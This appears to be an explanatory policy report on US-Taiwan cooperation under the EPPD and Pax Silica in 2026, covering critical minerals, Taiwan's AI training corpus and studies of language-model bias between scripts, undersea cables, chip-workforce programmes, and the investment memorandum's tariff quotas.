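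The obstacle could be overcome. The EU is not a country either, and it signed. Governments have also found suitable wording for Taiwan before, admitting it to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". Helberg's remark about the text is consistent with a search for similar wording.

Poor planning may also have played a part at the start. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* called the choice of partners "a bit haphazard" and criticised the decision to leave Taiwan, Canada and the EU as guests. The EU has since signed, but Taiwan and Canada remain outside, and Bean listed Canada's absence among the criticisms of the group after the June summit.

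Taiwan loses little legally by staying outside, because the signatories have no binding rights that it lacks. They offer access to the AI tech stack to "trusted partners", a term they did not limit to signatories. Taiwan may lose more in influence if smaller groups of members begin to write standards that Taiwanese companies then have to meet. Taiwan's government also values attendance itself. After the June summit, its foreign ministry said that working with the United States and other partners on supply chains would help widen Taiwan's international space, CNA reported.

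By early December 2026, neither Washington nor Taipei had given a date for Taiwan to sign. Taiwan was also not among the ten signers in San Francisco. More than half of the declaration's signatories were not among them either, so Taiwan's absence is weak evidence of Washington's view of Taiwan in particular.

### What the June summit produced

The summit on 25 and 26 June produced two programmes and a joint statement on AI policy. Taiwan's representative attended, but no public account shows that Taiwan has a formal role in any of them.

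The most concrete of the three is PaxPass, a system for moving AI-related goods through customs. It would combine shipping records and customs declarations, verify cargo cryptographically and use AI to estimate which shipments are risky. Inspectors could then focus on those and let trusted shipments through faster. At the summit, the United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance to PaxPass, which is to begin in Panama.

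The State Department accepted applications from 12 to 20 August. Bureaucracy Times found that the public listing capped each award at $50 million but showed total programme funding of $0. As of 17 November, the outlet could not verify that anyone had received the money or started work. Bean put the project at $50 billion but almost certainly meant $50 million.

Helberg described the Panama project as a service for "Pax partners" that ship valuable AI goods through the country. He did not say whether that includes Taiwan. Bean says the plans for a second phase include Indonesia, which has not joined Pax Silica, so signing the declaration does not seem to be strictly required. Taiwanese exporters could benefit if the operators accept them as trusted shippers, but have no assurance of this yet.

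The second programme, Foundry School, was set up by the State Department and Stanford University to train entrepreneurs, engineers and leaders in advanced manufacturing across the "Pax Silica economies". Stanford and the department also plan a curriculum that institutions in those economies can adopt. The word "economies" could include Taiwan, and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum calls its members "economies" partly for that reason, but the announcements have not named any Taiwanese university or company. Taiwan has many experienced chip engineers, so it might be as useful a source of teachers for the school as of students.

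The policy document is the Declaration on AI Opportunity, formally titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Its signatories favour "pro-growth" regulation that lets companies test and deploy AI. According to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will look at exporting AI systems together to other countries. Like the Pax Silica Declaration, the statement sets out intentions but has no means of enforcing them.

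The ministry reported in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) that 35 countries and regions signed the AI statement. Not all of them belong to Pax Silica, though the number is sometimes mistaken for its membership. Bahrain signed without having joined the group, so Taiwan might be able to do the same. Focus Taiwan's report on the summit mentions Isabel Hou's attendance and the planned signing, but not a Taiwanese signature. CNA, which runs the site, would probably have reported one prominently, so it is more likely that Taiwan did not sign.

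These results are modest for a group with such wide initial aims. Bean, who supports the initiative, wrote after the summit that it had "few tangible outcomes to date" and urged Washington to announce specific investments and mineral purchases by the initiative's first anniversary. The State Department had said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure. According to Bureaucracy Times, public records do not show how much of this money Congress has approved or the department has spent.

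### Critical minerals: gallium and germanium

Pax Silica and the EPPD both have critical minerals on their agendas. These are raw materials that an economy needs and cannot easily replace if supplies stop. Gallium and germanium show why securing supplies is difficult, since chipmakers use small amounts but depend almost entirely on Chinese suppliers.

The two metals are used at different points in chipmaking. Germanium goes into the advanced logic chips themselves. In some transistors, manufacturers grow thin layers of silicon mixed with germanium, which strain the silicon and let current flow faster. In the newest transistor designs, they stack alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etch away the silicon-germanium to leave thin sheets of silicon that carry the current.

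Gallium is more important in the equipment around an AI processor than in the processor itself. Compounds such as gallium nitride and gallium arsenide handle high voltages and frequencies better than silicon, so manufacturers use them in power supplies, radio equipment and lasers. A gallium shortage would not immediately stop TSMC from making AI processors, but it could delay the power and communications parts that a data centre needs to run them.

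Gallium and germanium are usually by-products. Refiners recover gallium while turning bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and most germanium comes from zinc processing or coal ash. A country with the right ore still can't produce either metal unless its refineries have the equipment to separate and purify it, which China has on a large scale.

In August 2023 China began to require export licences for both metals. Short of a complete ban, officials can ask who will use the material and for what, and can delay or refuse an application, so foreign buyers cannot count on a licence when they plan production. The Stimson Center describes the controls as leverage in China's trade and technology conflict with the United States.

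Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024, according to the Stimson Center. Taiwanese fabs kept producing, so they presumably used stocks or bought from other countries, possibly including germanium that originated in China. Buying Chinese germanium through intermediaries can get a factory through a shortage, but it usually costs more and fails if China also restricts sales to the intermediaries.

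At the sixth round of the EPPD, the United States and Taiwan discussed cooperation on mining, refining, new sources and the recycling of electronic waste. Refining is the most important for gallium and germanium, because a new mine would not help much if its ore still had to go to China for processing. An aluminium or zinc company elsewhere could add recovery equipment to an existing plant, but it would need some protection against a sudden fall in prices, since Chinese producers could increase their exports just as it began production. Pax Silica's signatories say they want to address this sort of practice.

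Recycling would suit Taiwan because it has many electronics companies and little mining. Factory scrap is the easier place to start because it is relatively clean and its owners know what it contains. Old phones and computers contain tiny amounts of each metal spread over many parts, so collecting the devices and separating the metals costs more. The two sides have not named a refinery or recycling plant, a budget or a production target.

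Japan's experience gives a rough idea of how long it takes to build a new supply chain. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan, China restricted its exports of rare earths, a different group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Japan then began developing other sources, an effort the Stimson Center describes as 15 years long. Adding recovery equipment to a working refinery should be faster than opening a mine, but it is unlikely to provide much protection within a year or two.

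Pax Silica could help by bringing in countries with minerals. At the June summit, Helberg announced plans for an economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, and hoped it would be the first of several. Taiwan is not a party to that project but could benefit indirectly, since more metal on the world market would give its companies more suppliers.

### The helium shortage of 2026

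The disruption that hit chipmakers in 2026 did not come from China. Fabs use helium to prevent unwanted reactions, because it is inert, and to cool wafers during processing, because it conducts heat well.

Helium comes mainly from natural gas. The war in Iran forced Qatar, the source of about a third of the world's supply, to halt production. By late March technology executives were reporting effects on their supply chains, and in May the Stimson Center described the shortage as ongoing. Companies cannot stockpile several years' worth, because liquid helium slowly warms and escapes from its containers.

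Qatar had joined Pax Silica in January, weeks before the war began. It was the kind of trusted supplier that the group wants its members to use, but its political commitment did not keep the gas flowing. The United States, which leads the group, was fighting in the war. A Taiwanese fab that replaces a Chinese supplier with a friendly one removes the risk of a Chinese export ban, but to protect itself against a shortage like this one, it also needs suppliers in different regions and equipment to recover and reuse the gas.

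## What does the cooperation on AI cover besides chips?

At the sixth round, the United States and Taiwan also discussed Chinese-language training data, robotics, AI exports to other countries, communications networks and skilled workers. By December 2026, they had done the most on training workers, through university agreements and a few extra scholarships. Taiwan had largely by itself built a public collection of text for AI models. There was no public sign of a joint project in robotics, satellites or AI exports.

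### Why Taiwan wants its own training data

A training corpus is a large collection of text used to train a language model. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The model learns vocabulary, facts and opinions this way, so whatever is common in the corpus tends to be common in its answers.

People in Taiwan write Chinese in traditional characters, while people in mainland China use simplified ones. The mainland has about sixty times as many people and produces far more text. Software can convert one script to the other, but converting character by character doesn't change the words, and the two places often use different words for the same thing. A computer mouse is *shubiao* on the mainland and *huashu* in Taiwan.

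*Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 110 such terms. It gave each model a definition in one script and asked for the matching word, repeating every question 15 times. Ten models gave the right regional word more often in simplified Chinese, and all 11 were more likely to use the other region's word when asked in traditional characters. For example, the Chinese model Qwen-1.5 correctly identified a pineapple from a description in simplified Chinese but answered "papaya" in traditional.

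The researchers attributed the gap partly to a shortage of training text containing Taiwan's terms. Even Taiwan-LLM, a model built for Taiwan, showed the gap. But these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. The bias also does not always disadvantage Taiwan, since most of the models favoured Taiwanese names when Lyu and colleagues asked them to pick an employee from a list.

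A model's political answers can also depend on the script of the question. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) asked a model from the American company Nvidia whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The probability of a "yes" was 91 per cent in simplified characters, 6 per cent in traditional characters and 3 per cent in English. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced no such gap between scripts.

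Web text is a likely explanation. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that simplified text about Taiwan used Beijing's preferred terms 3.7 times as often as traditional text did. A model prompted in simplified characters may therefore respond the way a mainland website would. Ko, a member of Taiwan's Legislative Yuan, scored the models against the constitutional position of the Republic of China, so the results measure political stance more than general accuracy.

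They also suggest that Taiwanese users of Nvidia's model have less to worry about than the 91 per cent figure implies, since they normally write in traditional characters. But the version of the Chinese model Qwen that Ko tested accepted Beijing's claim in both scripts. In Ko's earlier *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 17 models on ten questions in traditional Chinese and English, another Qwen model failed every question in both languages, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed them all.

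More Taiwanese text would not necessarily fix this. Chinese rules forbid public AI services from generating content that would "undermine national unity", so a Chinese developer has reason to keep Beijing's position in its models whatever the training text says. Taiwan can avoid the problem by using other models, but those models still need enough local text to be useful. The State Department has not explained its interest in the subject. American AI companies would presumably gain if Taiwanese customers chose their products over free Chinese models.

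### The Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus

Taiwan's digital ministry opened its Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus on 24 December 2025, a month before the dialogue. "Sovereign AI" means AI that a country can build and control with its own data and computers. More than 200 government agencies had contributed 2,000 datasets with 600 million tokens, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online*. The datasets include records of public art and cultural property, as well as dictionaries of Mandarin, Taiwanese and Hakka, a language of one of Taiwan's larger minorities.

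The ministry also wrote standard licence terms with Taiwan's intellectual property office. Without them, a developer would have to negotiate with each owner of the text or risk a copyright dispute. Suitable text was also hard to find. Only about 1,000 of the more than 50,000 open datasets published by Taiwan's government consisted of text, according to an official quoted by CNA. Many of the others are tables of figures or locations, which do little to teach a model Taiwanese usage.

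The corpus reached 1.1 billion tokens by late January, the Taipei Times reported. It later passed 1.5 billion, including 20 million tokens of Hakka material, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (*MODA's Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Has Added 20 Million Tokens*).

The government's corpus is still very small. In 2024, a group of Taiwanese companies and National Taiwan University trained a model called TAME on nearly 500 billion tokens, more than 300 times as many as the corpus contains. TAME did better than 89 per cent of the people who had taken the previous year's Taiwanese bar exam, according to the Taipei Times, and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o. Developers could not train a capable general model from scratch on the government's corpus alone, but they can use it to adapt an existing model. The dictionaries could supply some of the vocabulary that the models in the 2025 test lacked.

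Taiwan's state-backed model, TAIDE, fits this approach. The National Science and Technology Council started the project in April 2023, and agriculture, health care and manufacturing already use the model. The head of the computing centre that works on it said that replacing ChatGPT "was never the idea", according to a feature on OCAC News, a Taiwanese government news site. Taiwan's sovereign AI relies a good deal on American technology. Hon Hai, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones and AI servers, launched its own traditional Chinese model in March 2025 with technical help from Nvidia, as Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai unveils new traditional Chinese language AI model* (2025) reported. TAME's developers also used an Nvidia supercomputer in Kaohsiung.

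In January the two governments were still discussing what to do together on language data. Google, TAIDE and other developers have since applied to use the corpus, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Government Supports AI Through Open Data*. If Google trains its models on the text, Taiwanese users could benefit without switching to a local product. But any developer can apply, so Google did not need the dialogue to do so, and applying does not mean it has used the data.

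### Robotics

Taiwan's economics ministry listed "advanced robotics" beside AI technology as an area for company partnerships. Robots suit the two economies fairly well. American companies are good at developing models that interpret a robot's camera images and choose its movements, and Taiwan's large machine-tool industry makes the precise motors, gears and bearings that robots need. Taiwanese parts would give Washington an alternative to Chinese ones, and robots could do some of the work for which Taiwan's factories cannot find people.

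Raymond Greene, the director of AIT in Taipei, said at a machine-tool show in March 2026 that combining American technology with Taiwanese manufacturing could strengthen supply chains and open emerging markets. He named advanced manufacturing and AI as areas for future cooperation, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

The two governments have not named a joint robotics programme, a budget or a participating company. They also have not proposed a vetting scheme for robots like the one they discussed for drones. Companies can form partnerships without government help, so the dialogue may contribute mainly by introducing them to each other.

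### AI exports to third countries

The two sides also want to sell "trusted AI systems" abroad together, but have not defined the term. American policy suggests what they mean. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, so that allies would not depend on Chinese suppliers. Taiwanese companies make the chips and build many of the servers for such packages. A joint project could be a data centre for a foreign government, with Taiwanese servers and American models.

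The Philippines and Latin America are the places named, probably for different reasons. The Philippines lies just south of Taiwan in the "first island chain", the line of islands off East Asia that matters to American military planning. BowerGroupAsia interpreted its inclusion as an attempt to link the chain through shared economic interests, without new security commitments. Several of the few governments that still recognise Taiwan, including those of Paraguay and Guatemala, are in Latin America, so Taipei has a diplomatic reason to invest there.

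A week before the dialogue, Taiwan's digital and foreign ministers agreed to help "allied countries" build AI infrastructure, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Connecting with the World Through Digital Capabilities*. In Taiwan, the term usually means countries that recognise Taiwan. The Philippines does not recognise Taiwan, so work there would probably have to go through companies or unofficial offices.

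Neither side has announced a joint AI project in either region. The nearest example is PaxPass, the customs system the United States plans to start in Panama. It would help AI equipment cross borders, but it would not supply a country with AI, and Taiwan has no known part in it. An export project would need a buyer with enough money and electricity to run the system, which may be harder to arrange than the hardware.

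### Undersea cables

The digital infrastructure item concerns Taiwan's links to the rest of the world. Almost all of the island's international data travels through undersea cables. About 14 international cables come ashore in Taiwan, and about ten others connect its own islands. Banks, cloud services and chip designers depend on them. If one breaks, telecoms companies can reroute its data through the others, but each further break leaves less spare capacity.

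Ships can cut a cable by dragging an anchor or fishing gear across it. Three recent cases had quite different consequences:

- **February 2023:** Two cables to the Matsu Islands, a Taiwanese-held group close to the Chinese coast, broke within a week. Taiwanese officials suspected a Chinese fishing boat and a Chinese cargo ship. About 14,000 residents had very limited internet access for some 50 days.
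- **January 2025:** Taiwan suspected the cargo ship Shunxing39 of damaging an international cable off its northern coast on 3 January. Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, rerouted the traffic, so most users noticed little. The ship sailed on to South Korea.
- **February 2025:** The coast guard detained the Hong Tai 58, a ship with a Togolese flag and a Chinese crew, after a cable between Taiwan and the Penghu Islands broke on 25 February. In June a Taiwanese court sentenced the captain to three years in prison.

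Sabotage is difficult to prove because an anchor can do the same damage by accident, and cables also fail from ordinary wear. Even when the damage is deliberate, the authorities have to reach the ship before it leaves, as they did with the Hong Tai 58 but not with the Shunxing39.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said after the dialogue that it was tightening the monitoring of ships with flags of convenience. These ships are registered in countries with which their owners have little connection, so the owners are harder to trace. Taiwan is also applying heavier criminal penalties for damaging cables, running protection drills with operators and subsidising new cables, landing stations and microwave links. Chunghwa Telecom has joined two international maintenance agreements, which should make repairs easier to arrange.

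Taiwan is doing most of this work itself. The United States expressed an intention to build "trusted connectivity" with Taiwan and other countries. The two sides did not announce a joint patrol, a repair ship or money for a new cable.

### What satellites can replace

Low-orbit satellites can keep essential communications going if several cables fail. They orbit at several hundred to about 1,200 kilometres, much closer than older communications satellites, so signals arrive with less delay. Each one passes overhead in minutes, so an operator needs a large fleet to provide continuous service. An antenna on the ground sends data to a satellite, which passes it to a ground station connected to the internet. If Taiwan's cables were down, the station would have to be abroad, and the data might have to pass between satellites to reach it.

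Satellites are limited mainly by their capacity. A modern cable can carry hundreds of terabits (trillions of bits) per second, while a satellite carries a small fraction of that and shares it among everyone in its coverage area. Satellites could connect government offices, hospitals, rescue teams and some businesses, but they could not carry the ordinary traffic of Taiwan's 23 million people or the data that large cloud services move every day. Microwave links between islands are another useful backup, but only over fairly short distances.

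Taiwan already has access through Chunghwa Telecom to satellites run by the European operator Eutelsat OneWeb. After the January dialogue, the digital ministry said it would explore cooperation with American providers, without naming any. A second network would protect Taiwan if the first failed or a commercial dispute arose with its operator. Earlier talks with SpaceX, which runs the Starlink network, stalled because Taiwan required local majority ownership and the company wanted control. Accounts of the January dialogue mention no change to that rule.

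### From 5G to 6G

The two sides had already agreed on how to judge network suppliers before the first EPPD round. On 26 August 2020, AIT and TECRO issued a declaration on fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Declaration on 5G Security* (2020) set out four questions for assessing a company:

- Does a foreign government control it without independent review by a court?
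- Is its financing open and transparent?
- Are its ownership, partnerships and management transparent?
- Does it show a commitment to innovation and respect intellectual property?

The declaration names no company, but the first question clearly applies to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. AIT and TECRO favoured replacing untrusted equipment at the end of its normal life, which is cheaper than removing it at once but can leave risky equipment in use for years.

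As a precedent, the declaration is more precise than the public accounts of the 2026 round, which describe networks, AI systems and language data as "trusted" without a way to test for it. Officials could ask much the same questions about an AI developer, but they would need others too, because a company with transparent ownership can still make a model that gives unreliable answers.

In 2026 the two sides planned to work on supply chains for open networks and 6G, the next generation of mobile technology. Mobile operators have usually bought radio equipment and its software as a package from one company. Open networks use common interfaces, so an operator can combine products from several suppliers. This would let Taiwanese hardware makers and American software companies compete with Huawei without each having to offer a whole network. Operators do not expect to launch 6G until around 2030,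 so most of the work for now is on research and standards.

Later in the year, Taiwan's digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, met officials, think tanks and technology companies in Washington to discuss AI and cybersecurity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026).

### The AI academy and semiconductor training

The "AI academy" was still only a proposal after the sixth round. Officials did not say whether it would be a school, an online course or a network of existing universities. There was no public sign of progress by early December 2026.

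Taiwan's existing training policy suggests what an academy could teach. In July 2025 the digital ministry published guidelines for recognising AI skills in application, development and research. They refer to certificates from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, so American companies already have some influence on what Taiwanese employers look for. Taiwan also has its own certificate for "AI application planners". More than 21,000 people had signed up for it by July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *21,000 sign up for Taiwan's new AI certification as demand grows* (2026).

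Semiconductor training has advanced further, mostly through a separate education dialogue. At its fifth round in Taipei in January 2026, officials agreed on a three-year plan that includes training for the chip industry, according to the Ministry of Education's *U.S.–Taiwan Semiconductor Education Alliance Launched at Higher Education Networking Event in Florida*. On 27 May, a Taiwanese foundation for higher education and the American Association of State Colleges and Universities signed a letter of intent in Orlando to set up the alliance, which covers AI as well as chips. Officials from the State Department and the American Institute in Taiwan attended the signing. On 2 September, fifteen representatives of American universities toured a Kaohsiung university's training labs and a chip-packaging company.

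Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. to boost semiconductor workforce cooperation* (2026) reported that Greene announced further, fairly small measures at a workforce summit in Taipei on 31 August. A private donor had given the University of Arizona $20 million to help students study abroad, and the US-funded Fulbright programme would send two more graduate students to National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in 2027, according to 墨新聞's *接軌AIT強化臺美半導體人才培育措施* (2026). Greene hoped the measures would encourage other institutions to create similar opportunities.

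The two sides also signed a document on training students from education to employment. FTV News' *Taiwan and US sign MOU on chip workforce development* (2026) called it a memorandum of understanding in English and a letter of intent in Chinese. The document's main purpose is to bring more American students to Taiwan for practical experience. Taiwan's education minister, Cheng Ying-yao, said Taiwanese students would also gain from learning alongside Americans.

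Arizona has an interest because TSMC is building chip plants there. The University of Arizona and National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University were already planning a joint "Talent and Innovation Hub", which they discussed in Tucson on 12 and 13 August, according to the University of Arizona's *Arizona Taiwan Partnership Advances Semiconductor Talent and Innovation*. The plants need both technicians and researchers, and two graduate students will add little to the supply of either. University-wide agreements to exchange students and teachers could help more, if the universities find the money for the exchanges.

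The alliance had produced at least one such agreement by November. National Kaohsiung University of Science and Technology signed a memorandum with Boise State University in Idaho, which works closely with the American memory-chip maker Micron, as reported by 王 (2026) in *高科大 x 美國樹城州立大學簽署MOU 拓展半導體跨國育才*. They signed it while Taiwan's deputy education minister, Liu Kuo-wei, who had attended the January dialogue, was leading a delegation to the United States from 13 to 19 November. The Kaohsiung university also discussed sending American students to Taiwan for internships in 2027.

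### Taiwan's Ten AI Initiatives plan

Taiwan has its own broader programme, the Ten AI Initiatives Promotion Plan for 2025 to 2028. Lai's government wants to spread AI through the economy, train more specialists and increase domestic computing capacity. According to the Stimson Center, the plan presents AI partly as an answer to the falling birth rate and labour shortages. The digital ministry groups the government's tools under computing power, data, talent, marketing and funding. The work with Washington overlaps most with data and talent, and the public accounts of the January dialogue contain little on computing power within Taiwan.

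One reason for the plan is that AI could let factories, hospitals and offices manage with fewer people. But Taiwan first needs engineers to build and maintain the systems, and chipmakers want many of the same graduates. Short courses can teach office workers to use AI, but chip and AI researchers need years of study. American students may eventually help staff the plants in Arizona, but most are unlikely to take jobs in Taiwan.

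Energy may be the harder limit. Data centres and chip plants need a steady supply of electricity, and Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. It shut its last working nuclear reactor in May 2025. The Stimson Center also expects Taiwan to have difficulty finding enough fresh water, which data centres use for cooling and chipmakers use for cleaning wafers. During a severe drought in 2021, the government cut off irrigation to some farmland while chipmakers brought in water by truck.

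The Stimson Center suggests that a partnership with the United States, which has more than 4,000 data centres, could ease the strain on Taiwan's resources. Taiwanese developers could train large models on American computers and keep smaller systems at home. This would save electricity and water in Taiwan, but it would make the island's sovereign AI more dependent on undersea cables and a foreign supplier. Taiwan would still need enough computing power of its own to run essential services if the cables failed.

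## What do investment, tariff and tax terms mean for Taiwan's chipmakers?

The largest financial terms for Taiwan's chipmakers are in two deals signed shortly before and after the sixth EPPD round. Under the investment memorandum of 15 January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and those that build chip plants there may import a quota of chips free of a future tariff. The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), signed on 12 February, covers tariffs on other goods, export controls and dealings with China.

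By early December 2026 the United States had put only part of the memorandum into effect, and the ART had not taken effect. Washington had not announced the wider chip tariff, and Taiwan's government had not sent the ART to the Legislative Yuan. A bill to stop the two sides taxing the same income twice was pending in the US Senate.

### The January investment memorandum

The law firm Thompson Hine noted that AIT and TECRO did not release the memorandum's text when they signed it. Companies had to rely on a fact sheet from the same day, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. According to the fact sheet, Taiwanese chip and technology companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production of advanced semiconductors, energy and AI. Taiwan's government will provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees so that more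 companies can invest. The fact sheet gives no deadline for either sum and lists no projects.

The first $250 billion is investment by the companies themselves, which raise the capital, own the plants and bear any losses. The second is a promise by Taiwan's government to cover lenders' losses on the loans it guarantees. Suppose a Taiwanese chemicals supplier borrows $100 million to build near a fab in Arizona, and the government guarantees 80 per cent of the loan. The government spends nothing if the supplier repays the bank, but owes the bank $80 million if the supplier goes bankrupt and the bank recovers nothing.

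Officials and analysts often add the two sums together. *What's In the New US-Taiwan “Agreement on Reciprocal Trade”?*, from the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, refers to $500 billion in new investment. That total would be right only if banks lent the full guaranteed amount, companies spent all of it in the United States, and none of it paid for projects already counted in the first $250 billion. The company investment alone exceeds the value of all the goods the United States imported from Taiwan in 2025.

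It is unclear how much of the investment is additional. The Commerce Department calls it "new", but TSMC already had a $165 billion plan for Arizona, which would make up about two-thirds of the total if all of it counted. In September 2026 Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed a further $20 billion of investment, mainly from chip suppliers and AI server makers. The Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 reported that he counted it within the $500 billion, so it partly fulfils the January promise rather than adding to it.

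The guarantees are probably most useful to smaller companies, since TSMC can borrow cheaply on its own. A small supplier abroad also needs permits, power and waste treatment, which it may struggle to arrange for a single plant. The two sides plan industrial parks in the United States, and Kung's ministry was working on overseas science parks where large companies would bring their suppliers.

### How the chip quota would work

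The memorandum also covers tariffs under Section 232, a US law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. During an approved construction period, a Taiwanese company building new chip capacity in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once construction is finished, the duty-free limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity. The Commerce Department's fact sheet gives the same ratios.

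Suppose a company plans an American plant that can process 20,000 wafers a month. The table shows the company's monthly allowance in wafers' worth of chips, assuming the finished plant runs at full capacity and sells everything in the United States.

| | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in the American plant | 0 | 20,000 |
| Imports free of Section 232 duties | 50,000 | 30,000 |
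| Total supply free of those duties | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The total stays the same because the quota falls by exactly the new plant's capacity. The company gets time to build without losing its American customers to a tariff, then replaces some of its imports with local production. To supply more duty-free, it would have to build more American capacity.

If the company's customers want 60,000 wafers' worth of chips a month, 10,000 are over the quota in both periods. If the chips from each wafer are worth $20,000 and the above-quota rate is 15 per cent, the duty would be $30 million a month. If the company had no quota and the United States charged 25 per cent on all 60,000, the duty would be $300 million a month.

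A company might prefer to prolong construction, since it can make all its chips in Taiwan, where costs are lower, until construction ends. This is presumably why the exemption applies only during an approved period.

In September, Kung instead described the quota as 2.5 times the amount a company invests. The Commerce Department's version, which is based on capacity, is more reliable because it comes from an official summary, while Kung's comes from a news report. The difference matters because building costs are higher in the United States, so a company could invest a lot there and add little capacity.

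The published terms also do not define capacity, so officials could measure it in wafers, finished chips or sales. Many of the chips TSMC makes for other firms enter the United States inside servers that another company has assembled, so customs officers will need a rule for deciding whose quota covers them.

In June, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, asked the United States to settle the quotas and a list of exemptions before introducing the tariff. Until then, Cheng wanted the tariff delayed, "the later the better", according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

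The Stimson Center wrote that Taiwanese companies can avoid the Section 232 tariffs only by investing in a certain amount of US production. That would favour TSMC over a smaller maker of older chips that cannot afford to build abroad.

### Which chip tariffs are in force

The United States has charged a 25 per cent tariff on some advanced computing chips since 15 January 2026. The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research and development, start-ups and the public sector, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. Most AI processors from Taiwan that go into American data centres therefore avoid it. It can still apply to chips for other uses or chips imported only for re-export.

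A US government review that could remove the data-centre exemption was due by 1 July, but the government had not published the result by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. Removing the exemption would raise the cost of the chips American cloud companies need most, which gives Washington a reason to be careful.

The White House also announced in January that a second, broader chip tariff could follow its trade negotiations. On 2 September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described this tariff as "targeted" and said that companies producing in the United States would not pay it, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). He gave no rate, starting date or list of products.

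By 26 November, the United States had still not announced the broader tariff. Cheng said Taiwan had nevertheless secured a zero rate within the quota and 15 per cent or less outside it, as reported by 謝 (2026) in *美國「232調查」 鄭麗君：無人機獲15%不疊加為全球最低*. The 15 per cent figure comes from Taipei. In its fact sheet, the United States promises only an unspecified "lower preferential" rate above the quota.

A separate tariff covers polysilicon, the purified silicon that manufacturers grow into crystals and cut into wafers. Trump signed a proclamation on 6 August setting the rate at 15 per cent from 4 December, according to Chuang (2026) in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*. The tariff could raise costs for Taiwanese companies that import silicon materials for their American plants.

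In August, Taiwan's cabinet cited exemptions for chip companies with US investments, but in late November Cheng said Taiwan was still negotiating to exempt them from the polysilicon tariff. Companies in Arizona therefore could not assume that the investment memorandum already protected them.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC has expanded its Arizona plans several times since 2020. The Stimson Center noted that the company's one working fab there reportedly has high yields. High yields show that TSMC can make advanced chips efficiently outside Taiwan, which was in serious doubt when the project began. However, one fab is too small to meet most American demand.

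TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. At that pace, a fab started in 2026 would reach volume production around 2030. TSMC has since gained experience and brought more suppliers to Arizona, so it may build the later fabs faster. It also has to find enough technicians, electricity and water for them while it expands in Taiwan.

Making chips in the United States does not by itself move the whole supply chain there, because many AI chips also need advanced packaging, and most of TSMC's capacity for that is in Taiwan. If a wafer made in Arizona has to be packaged in Taiwan, an interruption there can still delay the finished processor. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona to avoid this.

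The Commerce Department presents the investment as a way to reverse a decline in US chipmaking. By its figures, the US share of the world's wafer fabrication fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to less than 10 per cent in 2024. Those figures cover all chips, so they do not show the share of advanced AI chips made in the United States.

### Do the two 40 per cent figures measure the same thing?

The Trump administration wants American plants to meet 40 per cent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, according to the Stimson Center. Taiwan's reply in February 2026 concerned a different measure, its own chip capacity. It said moving 40 per cent of that capacity to the United States was "impossible", in the words of a Reuters headline that the Stimson Center cites.

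Suppose American customers buy 100,000 wafers' worth of advanced chips a month, and Taiwan's fabs can make 150,000 for customers worldwide. To reach the American target of 40 per cent, plants in the United States would have to make 40,000. TSMC might make 25,000 of them, and other companies, such as Intel and Samsung, the rest. Taiwan would not have to close any fabs. Moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's capacity, by contrast, would mean transferring capacity for 60,000 wafers a month and leaving the island with 90,000.

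Washington could therefore reach its target even if Taipei refused to move 40 per cent of Taiwan's capacity. The Stimson Center cites the same Reuters report for the American target, so the two figures probably come from one argument in which each side meant something different. Taiwan's government had good reason to respond to the more alarming version, because many Taiwanese fear that moving plants would weaken the island's protection.

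The American target is still difficult to meet. If AI companies doubled their orders while the plants were being built, the target in this example would rise from 40,000 wafers to 80,000. Only one of TSMC's six planned Arizona fabs was running in May 2026, so the administration would need several more to open quickly, or large contributions from Intel and Samsung, to meet the target before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

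### What the ART requires

The ART deals mostly with goods other than chips. Taiwan would remove or reduce 99 per cent of its tariff barriers to American products, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The United States would tax most Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent or the normal tariff rate, whichever is higher. Taiwan also plans to facilitate purchases of $84.8 billion of American gas, oil, aircraft, power equipment and other goods from 2025 through 2029. The gas and power equipment could help power Taiwan's fabs.

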